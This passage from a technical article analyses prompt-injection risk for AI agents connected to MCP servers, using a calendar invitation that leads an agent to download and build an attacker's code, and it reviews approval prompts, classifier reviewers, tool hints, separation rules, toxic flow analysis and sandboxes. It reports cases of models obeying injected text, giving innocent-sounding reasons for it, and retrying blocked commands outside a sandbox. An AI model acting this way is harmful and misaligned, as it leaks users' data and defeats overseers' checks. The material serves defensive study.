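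For OpenAI's models, failure rates depend mainly on whether an attack is typed into a chat (direct) or arrives in other content (indirect). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI uses to search for weaknesses automatically. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on slightly fewer indirect attacks (3.32% and 2.94%), which is another reason to doubt that capability alone decides the outcome.

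The averages hide differences between types of tool. The security company NeuralTrust points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors but 0.910 on function calling, which is how a model requests a tool supplied by a developer. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven attacks on function calling worked. A command tool does its damage through a tool call, so someone who reads only the connector score could wrongly conclude that a calendar poses no danger.

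GPT-6 appears to be a modest improvement. In October 2026, the Chinese journalist 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect injection and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%. If these scores are read the same way, about 3% and 4% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI says the larger GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

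Anthropic reports lower attack success rates for coding tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows that attackers who adapted their instructions to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, a version of the same model, achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

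Later models seem to have kept most of this progress. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions, so good scores on injection tests don't show that it will resist every kind of hostile text. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the figures for earlier models may not apply to them.

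The coding tests are the best available guide to the risk with command tools, because programming agents often run shell commands. They suggest that an attack on a current model will usually fail. But at a success rate of 0.41%, 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of at least one success. The tests may also understate the risk for vague requests such as "take care of it", because an attacker's instruction may stand out more when the agent has a fairly well-defined job.

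These percentages are also a poor basis for ranking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because each company chooses its own attacks, and a more inventive attacker produces a higher rate against the same model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, while attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.09% of the time in the coding tests that Digital Applied describes. Opus 4.8 may be weaker, but a harder test could equally explain the difference.

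Some developers test a model without the protections included in the finished product, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use. Users of those products should therefore be somewhat safer than the results imply. People who connect the same model to a command tool through a host without such protections rely only on the model's own resistance to attacks.

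The security company Reco describes a case in which an explicit instruction to the model did not prevent an attack. Reco gave Claude Fable 5 access to customer records and instructed it to treat their contents as data and never to follow instructions in them. A note in one record contained an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. The model did so, and its stated reason was to check whether that company was already a customer prospect before drafting a follow-up message. This is a single case from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the unwanted call only searched a sales database. But the model produced its own innocent explanation for the call, and a user reading it would have had little reason to object.

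## What approval prompts and tool labels can and cannot stop

The host shows an approval prompt after the model requests a tool call and before the client sends the request to the server. In the calendar attack, the stranger's text is already in the model's context by then, so denying approval can only stop the command.

A server can also request confirmation through elicitation, a feature that lets it send a question for the host to show the user. Not every host supports elicitation, and the specification doesn't say whether a server should proceed or refuse when it's unavailable. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the source code of servers and hosts for confirmation steps. They count tools that run arbitrary commands as destructive, and estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in MCP's official registry have no confirmation of their own. Of 25 popular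 open-source applications, 16 run an ordinary MCP tool call without any approval step by default. Some developers expect the other side to handle confirmation. For example, one server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developer expects hosts to "gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Other servers refuse to act unless the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`. This is a weak check because any model that can call the tool can also fill in the argument. Yao and colleagues hid an instruction to delete an extra note in the text that a tool returned. Even when the instruction didn't mention the argument, the models supplied it and succeeded in 127 of their 169 attempts to delete the note. These were all low-cost models, and stronger ones may follow such instructions less often.

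### What the user sees

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user can see the command, but its effects also depend on the files it opens and the programs it starts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they don't show how often a prompt prevents it.

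Even someone who understands commands can approve a harmful one. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find research papers and compare them with a confidential project. One paper contains an attacker's instruction to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the project's design document. The user, who has already approved several harmless commands, sees a request to install a comparison tool, then a request to use it. Both requests fit the task, and neither shows that the attacker wrote the package or that it will send the document to the attacker's server.

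Kim and colleagues propose prompting the user about a command's effects instead. Their shell runs the command in a sandbox, sets aside its changes to files, and prompts the user about any that break its rules. It blocks a forbidden network request before prompting the user, because nobody can recall data once it has left the computer. The user would then learn that a confidential document was about to go to an outside server. The shell must track which data is confidential and which came from strangers for this to work.

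### One-time, standing and automatic approval

A one-time approval covers a single call. In LayerX's demonstration, the user would probably have seen one prompt for the download and another for the build. A standing approval, often labelled "always allow", covers later calls to the same tool for the rest of the session or longer. Auto-approval covers every tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex both separate one-time approval from broader permission.

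Standing approval grants little when a tool only reads calendar events, but for a command tool it is nearly as broad as auto-approval. Hosts may let users limit the approval to certain commands, but people often choose limits that exclude very little. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice, at another 43%.

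Full auto-approval is more common among experienced users. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had switched it off themselves. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike frequent prompts but never turn them off stop using the product before their 750th session.

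Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well for an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it is much less useful against an injected command, which can upload a file before anyone has read the line on the screen.

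### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands a programming agent requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too.

An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

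The testers had less to lose because they worked in a specially built environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake. But the planted commands were easier to recognise than a real attacker's would be, and a tester who misses a clearly dangerous command is unlikely to stop a build command that came from a calendar event. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual prompts.

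Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are presumably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Plan approval wouldn't have helped much in the calendar attack, though, because a plan to "check the calendar and handle new tasks" would have looked fine before the model read the event.

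Refusing a command may not end the attempt. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was still staying within the boundary.

### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to approve commands. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans since August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions extend this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users will therefore rarely be asked to approve individual commands.

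The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, which leans towards blocking, allows or flags each action. The classifier then reasons about flagged actions before making a final decision. If it blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host goes back to prompting the user for approval.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the requested tool calls, but removes tool outputs and Claude's explanations. Text in a hostile calendar event therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decision. In LayerX's case, the classifier would receive a request to check the calendar and "take care of it", followed by commands to download a repository and build it. One of the default rules blocks running code cloned from outside repositories, so the classifier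 should stop the build.

The classifier might still get this wrong. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Take care of it" is at least as vague. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites tests in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

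In Anthropic's first published tests, the two stages together made these errors:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed | 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked | 0.4% |

The quick filter alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions (6.6% and 1.8%), but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The safety company Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic's subsequent changes reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

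The classifier did far better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total only to 943. A careful reviewer might catch more, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

These results don't show how well the classifier stops injected instructions. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result. The same tests are more informative about OpenAI's Codex, because GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on.

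According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up before deciding. It can check facts that Claude Code's classifier has to guess, such as whether a file belongs to the user's project. But this also lets an attacker's text reach the reviewer. The two products run different models, so comparing their attack rates doesn't show which design is better.

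### The four tool hints

A host that doesn't want to ask about every call needs some way to choose. MCP lets a server attach four optional labels, called hints, to each tool. The table gives their defaults and the values an honest developer might choose for a calendar reader and a command tool:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Calendar reader | Command tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False |
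| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | True | Not applicable | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Not applicable | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | True | True |

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest a use for each tool label. A host could skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive call, and safely retry an idempotent call after a failure. It could also check an open-world tool's output for untrusted content.

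The command tool's correct hint values are the same as the worst-case defaults, so labelling it honestly gives the host no new information. In practice, the hints mainly help a host decide which prompts it can skip.

Yao and colleagues found that VS Code normally asks before it calls an MCP tool but skips the prompt if the server marks the tool as read-only. That label is accurate for the calendar reader, because listing events doesn't change the calendar. The call could then run without a prompt, even though the danger comes from the stranger's text it brings back.

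An approval prompt before a calendar read would do little good. The user has just asked about their calendar and would approve the call, and the host can't show them a hostile event before fetching it. `openWorldHint` is more useful here because the host can act on it after the call. However, a developer might reasonably consider a personal calendar closed and set the hint to false, even though an invitation from outside can contain hostile text.

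A host that automatically approves every read-only tool would approve a web page reader, which changes nothing on the user's computer but can send private data out in the addresses it requests.

### Why a host can't rely on the hints

During the original review of tool labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

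In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe the limits of these labels. A server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Even an accurate label doesn't restrict what a tool can do, so anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. Labels also don't help the model resist injected instructions. And each label describes only one tool, so the calendar reader has the same label whether or not a command tool is connected.

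Many servers don't use the hints at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. Developers seem to label either all of a server's tools or none of them, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools on remote servers, but one publisher supplied almost half of those 98,291 tools. Without that publisher, the share with a hint was 52.8%.

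The defaults are meant to make a host assume the worst when a hint is missing, so that the omission does no harm, but few hosts make that assumption. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and development kits, and in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether an ordinary call ran.

To estimate what better defaults would achieve, researchers paired 269 destructive tools with each of 25 applications. After weighting the tools to represent the registry, they found that the call would run without enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs. If every application required approval for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases involve destructive tools that their servers had labelled as safe. False labels are therefore a real problem, but a much smaller one than applications that never require approval.

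The drawback would be many more prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs requiring the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Anthropic's testers quickly stopped refusing dangerous commands, so some of the added protection would probably be lost over time.

### Asking again after a stranger's text arrives

A host could keep prompts rare by asking for approval only when the session has become more dangerous. The maintainers suggest treating a session as tainted once a tool brings in untrusted content, and tightening approvals from then on.

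Suppose a user has given a command tool standing approval and then asks about the calendar. The calendar reader runs without a prompt, but it is open-world, so the host marks the session as tainted when the events arrive. If the model then requests a command, the host asks the user to approve it despite the standing approval. The host can also explain why it is asking, for instance by telling the user that Claude wants to download a program after reading an invitation from an outside address. That would give the user a reason for suspicion that the command alone does not. This rule would have interrupted LayerX's attack even with prompts switched off, as long as the host didn't let that setting override it.

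The mark has to last as long as the text can influence the model, which is normally until the end of the session because the host keeps the whole conversation. The rule should also cover every tool that can send data out, including read-only ones such as a web page reader.

But most useful sessions would soon be tainted. Tools without hints count as open-world by default, and a programming agent may read a web page within its first few steps. From then on, the user would face a prompt for every command, and fatigue would set in again. Blocking the commands would avoid the prompts but prevent the user from asking the agent to carry out tasks listed in someone else's meeting minutes. A reasonable compromise might be to ask only about commands that download or run new code, send data or delete files. However, the host would have to recognise those commands from their text, which is unreliable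 for the reasons given above.

### Proposals for new labels

The existing hints apply to a whole tool, so a host can't use them to identify a single event that came from a stranger. The trust and sensitivity labels proposed by GitHub and OpenAI would address this. According to *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by the developer gyorgy, servers could use them to mark returned data as sensitive, private or possibly malicious and to record where it came from. The labels would still depend on what the server declares.

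None of this is in the specification of 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists the proposal as a draft, along with three others on tool labels and related features. By May, the maintainers had accepted or finalised 36 proposals on all subjects, according to the protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, but none added trust or sensitivity labels.

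The charter set up the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which collects examples of how people use the hints and reviews proposals for new ones. Its two facilitators, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, also wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal. The group can recommend changes but can't adopt them. According to the Model Context Protocol, an interest group usually defines a problem, and a working group then develops a solution and sponsors the proposal. Server and host developers would still have to implement any label that became part of the standard.

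Another draft on the group's agenda would add preflight checks, in which the host queries a server about a particular call before making it. A command server could then label listing a folder as harmless and deleting one as harmful. A build command would be harder to label because its effects depend on a file that the attacker may have written.

The group is also considering whether to label tool responses as well as tools. This would suit calendars, because a calendar server usually has a record of who organised each event. It could mark an outsider's invitation as untrusted without marking the user's own appointments. The host would then tighten approvals only when the invitation entered the conversation. An invitation sent from a colleague's hijacked account would probably still count as trusted.

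## Separating the servers and confining the command tool

Approval prompts and tool labels work only if a person or a second model detects a bad command in time. Users can avoid relying on this by keeping data connectors and command tools in separate sessions.

### Keeping the two kinds of server apart

One method is to keep two profiles, or saved sets of servers. An office profile might contain email and the calendar, while a programming profile might contain the command tool and a project folder. If the host has no profiles, the user can do office work in one application and programming in another. Separate operating-system accounts separate them more strongly, because a command tool running under one account normally can't open a calendar token saved under the other.

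Worktrees don't provide this kind of separation, though programmers might think they do. A worktree gives each agent its own copy of a project's files, so that their changes don't collide. As Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* points out, it doesn't separate the agents' access to the machine or to external services.

A developer can also split the work between agents. The main agent has the command tool and sends its questions about the calendar to a second agent, which has only the calendar connector. This protects the main agent only if the second agent's answers don't repeat the stranger's instructions.

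Companies can enforce separation with a list of permitted servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a default policy, "Allow all", and a stricter one, "Registry only", which blocks every server outside the company's own registry. For a remote server, the control checks the name and address. When the preview began, it checked only the name of a local server, so a developer could run a different program under an approved name. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers. Following this advice would also block local command servers, but not a shell built into the host.

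If a calendar and a command tool are both on a company's list of permitted servers, the list has to differ by role to keep them apart, so that sales staff get the calendar and programmers get the command tool. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend listing permitted tools for each role as well as permitted servers. They observe that almost all hosts automatically accept new tools from a connected server. A server that was approved as a calendar reader could therefore add a more powerful tool in an update.

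### What leaks back between sessions

Suppose a user asks the office session for a list of the week's tasks. The list includes LayerX's instruction to fetch a repository and build it, and the user pastes the whole list into the programming session. The stranger's text has then reached the command tool despite the separation. The model also has less reason to suspect the instruction, because it is in the user's own message and no longer shows who wrote it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer might also mistake the instruction for the user's, since it ignores tool outputs but reads what the user types.

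The text can also cross through a shared folder or through a memory that the host uses in every conversation. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts text as attacker-controlled whenever an attacker could have influenced it, even if it is stored on the user's disk in a downloaded repository or a cached response.

Passing on less reduces the leak. A programming session that has to schedule a test run around a meeting needs only a date, a time and a duration. If the receiving program accepts only those three values, they can't contain an instruction. But if the user wants the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the programming session needs the report itself. The user then can't keep the text away from the command tool, and has to limit what the tool can do.

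### Meta's Rule of Two

The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published on 31 October 2025, separates capabilities instead of servers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, or communicate externally.

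A new session here means a context window with none of the earlier text in it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check.

An agent with a calendar connector and an unrestricted command tool has all three properties. Strangers can send invitations (A), the agent can read the user's private appointments and files (B), and its commands can change files and send data out (C). Under the rule, this agent should not run with approval prompts switched off.

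The calendar server could remove A by returning only events from the user and trusted colleagues. Meta describes a similar design, in which a programming agent filters its data by author and a person can review anything the filter wrongly excludes. But the user would no longer see meetings with outsiders.

Removing B, access to private data, is difficult because the calendar is itself private. Even if the command tool ran on an empty machine, the agent could still read the user's appointments. Removing C, the ability to change or send anything, would leave a command tool of little use to most programmers. The practical option is to have a person confirm each consequential action, as Meta suggests for a travel assistant that makes bookings.

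The order of work can also reduce the risk. Meta allows an agent to switch between configurations within a session if the switch breaks the attack path. In its example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A calendar user could do the programming first and have the host remove the command tool before opening the calendar. The reverse order would be unsafe, because the invitation would still be in the context when the host added the command tool.

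Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Willison objected that untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can cause harm together, even without private data. For instance, a malicious invitation could make a command tool on an otherwise empty machine send spam or attack other computers. Meta accepted the objection, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum requirement.

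Allowing human approval is a more serious weakness for command tools. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused even a clearly dangerous command. A session can therefore satisfy the rule even though its only safeguard usually fails. The rule is also unclear about whether saving to the agent's memory counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an attack could begin in one session and finish in another without either session exceeding the limit.

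Willison nevertheless called the rule the best practical advice available in November 2025, partly because of a paper published that October. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attackers who could adapt their wording beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models resist injection much better.

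### Finding dangerous combinations with toxic flow analysis

Few users could apply such a rule by hand to a host with dozens of tools. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, proposed automating the check with toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker could use to cause harm, even if each tool is harmless on its own.

The analysis starts with a list of every tool in the session. A program then labels each one. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* uses four labels: untrusted content, private data, public sink (a tool that can send information to an attacker) and destructive. A tool can have several labels. The program builds a graph of the possible sequences, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the model could call them in that order. Finally, it searches the graph for dangerous patterns and scores each match.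 A data-leak flow combines untrusted content, private data and a public sink, while a destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a destructive tool.

Take a session with three servers, for the calendar, the user's own notes and commands. A reasonable analyst would label their tools like this:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` (calendar) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
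| `create_event` (calendar) | No | No | Yes | No |
| `search_notes` (notes) | No | Yes | No | No |
| `run_command` (command) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

`create_event` is a public sink because it can invite guests, who then receive the event's description. `run_command` has every label because it can download a page and read, upload or delete a file.

The host lets the model call any tool after any other, so the graph has an arrow between every pair. To count the data-leak flows, multiply the number of tools with each of the three labels: 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. There are 2 × 1 = 2 destructive flows. The same arithmetic shows the effect of removing a tool:

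| Change to the session | Data-leak flows | Destructive flows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Remove `list_events` | 4 | 1 |
| Remove `run_command` | 2 | 0 |
| Remove `run_command` and stop `create_event` inviting guests | 0 | 0 |

Removing the command tool prevents the original calendar attack, but an attacker could still steal data from the notes or the calendar. The attacker could send an invitation with instructions for the model to search the notes or read the other appointments, put the results in an event description, and invite the attacker to that event.

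Invariant Labs argues that a proper check has to consider every possible combination of tools, and 20 tools have more than a million. The labels make this manageable, because if the model can call the tools in any order, a session contains a data-leak flow whenever each of the three labels appears at least once. The graph is more useful when the host forbids some sequences, such as running a command after reading the calendar, because the program can then check whether another route to a leak remains.

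### False alarms and missed flows

The result depends on how accurate the labels are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a program called MCPSec and tested how well it can judge tools from their descriptions alone. It looks for tools that could carry an attacker's instructions into the model's context, which is roughly what the untrusted-content label means. They sampled 177 tools from 20 popular servers and confirmed by controlled tests that 95 were vulnerable, of which MCPSec found 94.

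It flagged 143 tools, though, and after reading the source code, the researchers judged the predicted attack implausible for 35 of them (24.5%) and only partly plausible for three more. In 24 of these 38 cases, the tool reduced the outside text to something like an identifier, a count or a status code. The 24.5% figure isn't a complete false-alarm rate, because the researchers could not establish that the tools they left unconfirmed were safe. It also doesn't directly measure the accuracy of Invariant Labs' scanner, but any program that relies on descriptions is likely to make similar mistakes.

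One wrong label can produce several false alarms. If a program wrongly labelled `search_notes` as untrusted, the example would have 18 data-leak flows instead of 12, and three destructive flows instead of two. Even a correct warning may be unhelpful, because a mail server that can read and send messages contains a data-leak flow by itself. Almost everyone who installs one would get a warning about the features they wanted. The analysis also doesn't estimate how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction.

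Missed flows are more dangerous. A graph of one session doesn't show text that travels to another session through a file or the clipboard. A scanner that reads only the list of MCP servers would miss a shell built into the host. A tool that writes files might be labeled "destructive" but not "public sink", even though it can plant a command that sends data out later. Invariant Labs says its method can also use data collected by monitoring agents as they run, which could reveal some sequences of tool calls that the tool descriptions don't suggest.

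Users can try the method with Agent Scan, the successor to Invariant Labs' original scanner. It finds the configuration files of hosts such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code and collects the tool descriptions from their servers. Snyk warns that the scanner must start each local server to do this, which runs whatever command the configuration contains. The scanner asks for consent first, and Snyk advises scanning unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk.

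*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, described the technique as promising but "still in its early stages" and rated it "Assess". In April 2026 Thoughtworks kept that rating but strongly encouraged teams working with agents to use the technique. That position seems about right, because the technique can show a company which combinations it has but can't block them.

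### What a sandbox restricts

If the user needs both servers, a sandbox can limit the damage when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine with a file system that is read-only except for chosen folders. The server should be able to connect only to approved network addresses, and it should not inherit credentials or environment variables from the user's computer. They also recommend limits on processor time, memory and disk space.

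The rule about credentials matters because a local program usually starts with a copy of its parent's environment variables, which often include API keys. A short command can print all of these variables, so an attacker could steal the keys even if the sandbox hid every private file, as long as the command had some way to send them out.

The effect of the calendar attack depends heavily on how strict these settings are. A loose sandbox might have defaults like Claude Code's, where commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder and can read most of the disk, and the user might also have approved connections to a popular code-hosting site. In a strict sandbox, commands can access only a copy of one project and have no credentials or network access.

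| Stage of the attack | Loose sandbox | Strict sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the event and requests the download | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The download | Succeeds if the repository is on the approved site | Fails |
| The build | Runs the attacker's program | Has none of the attacker's files to run |
| Reading private documents | Succeeds | Fails outside the project copy |
| Sending data out | Succeeds if the attacker has an account on the approved site | Fails |
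| Changing or deleting files | Limited to the project | Limited to the copy |

The strict sandbox stops LayerX's attack, but an attacker could put a different command in the event to alter the project's code. If the user later copies the altered code back and runs it outside the sandbox, it will have the user's full rights. Reviewing the changes first would help if the user notices the malicious line.

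The command's output also returns to the model, and the sandbox doesn't confine the calendar connector, so the model could still put part of the project's code in an event and invite the attacker to it. In toxic flow analysis, cutting off the sandbox's network access removes the public-sink label from `run_command` but not from `create_event`.

### Legitimate work that a strict sandbox breaks

A programmer in the strict sandbox couldn't install a package, download a colleague's changes or publish their own. Tests that use a live database would fail, as would programs that need files elsewhere in the user's home folder. Exceptions therefore accumulate, as in the configuration from *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a guide by the software company makandra, which blocks reading from the home folder and then restores access to several folders that programming tools need and to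 another project.

The guide's configuration also opens all Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs in Windows' built-in Linux system, this setting lets a sandboxed command start Windows programs on the main system.

Exceptions for whole programs are riskier. Docker, which runs software in containers, often doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users may let `docker compose` run outside it. That command follows instructions in a project file, and Anthropic warns that Claude can edit such a file and then run its instructions outside the sandbox. Microsoft recommends granting access to the folder or address that a blocked command needs instead of running the command unconfined.

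By default, Claude may also retry a command outside Claude Code's sandbox after it fails inside, which can undo the protection. Normally the user gets a prompt for the retry or the automatic reviewer checks it, but with all permissions bypassed, it runs without a prompt. In a setup like the one Anthropic attributed to LayerX, the sandbox might block the download, but the model could then retry it successfully outside. Strict sandbox mode prevents these retries.

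### Official guidance for local servers

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026, with contributors from Anthropic, Google, IBM and other companies. The paper advises that any server that opens files, runs commands or makes network connections on the host machine "should always run in a sandbox". It adds that ordinary containers are not a strong security boundary and suggests further isolation, for example with gVisor or Kata Containers.

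The Coalition for Secure AI also wants organisations to keep a list of approved servers with documented security reviews, and to search for unauthorised ones. A company that considers the risk of a dangerous tool call unacceptable can choose hosts whose approval prompts ordinary users cannot switch off. The group says running everything on one computer is suitable for development and personal use if sandboxed, but may not be enough for business systems that handle sensitive data.

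If a host offers one-click installation of local servers, the Model Context Protocol requires it to show the exact start command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. The protocol only recommends sandboxing the server, although sandboxing matters more than this approval against the calendar attack. The required dialog would show the harmless command that starts Desktop Commander, and would not appear again when an invitation led the model to use Desktop Commander.

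### What hosts do by default

In November 2025, Errico and colleagues reported that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts ran local MCP servers without a sandbox by default. Sandboxes have since become easier to find in the settings, but in most cases the user must still turn them on.

VS Code can sandbox individual local servers, with separate rules for file and network access. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* lists this as an optional setting available only on macOS and Linux. By default, VS Code relies on approval prompts, and Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* presents fewer prompts as a benefit of sandboxing. Reducing prompts is reasonable for a well-confined server but risky for one that can still read private files and reach the internet, because the user loses the prompt that might have revealed data theft.

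GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes a sandbox for the Copilot app and its command-line version that limits file access, network connections and the use of credentials. Users can turn it on or off unless their employer controls the setting, and changing it in one product doesn't change it in the other.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only the shell commands that Claude runs itself. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so turning on the sandbox would not confine Desktop Commander. To confine both the shell commands and the servers, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. If the built-in sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. On Windows, the built-in sandbox works only if the user runs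 Claude Code inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

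## Tracking where data came from before a command takes effect

A sandbox applies the same limits whatever a program has read. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but not if the requested address contains a line from the user's tax return. Information-flow control makes the limits depend on the data. The host labels everything the model reads, carries the labels over to whatever the model produces, and checks them before an action takes effect.

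The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for tracking where data came from in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how researchers have recently adapted it to check the tool calls of AI agents.

### Two labels and two rules

Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it. When a model or program combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was. Someone may read the result only if they were allowed to read every piece that went into it. Kim and colleagues give the example of two documents with different readers:

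{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both, because A could learn something from the second document or D something from the first. Adding public data removes nobody from the list of permitted readers, since everyone may read it.

Before each action, the host applies two rules:
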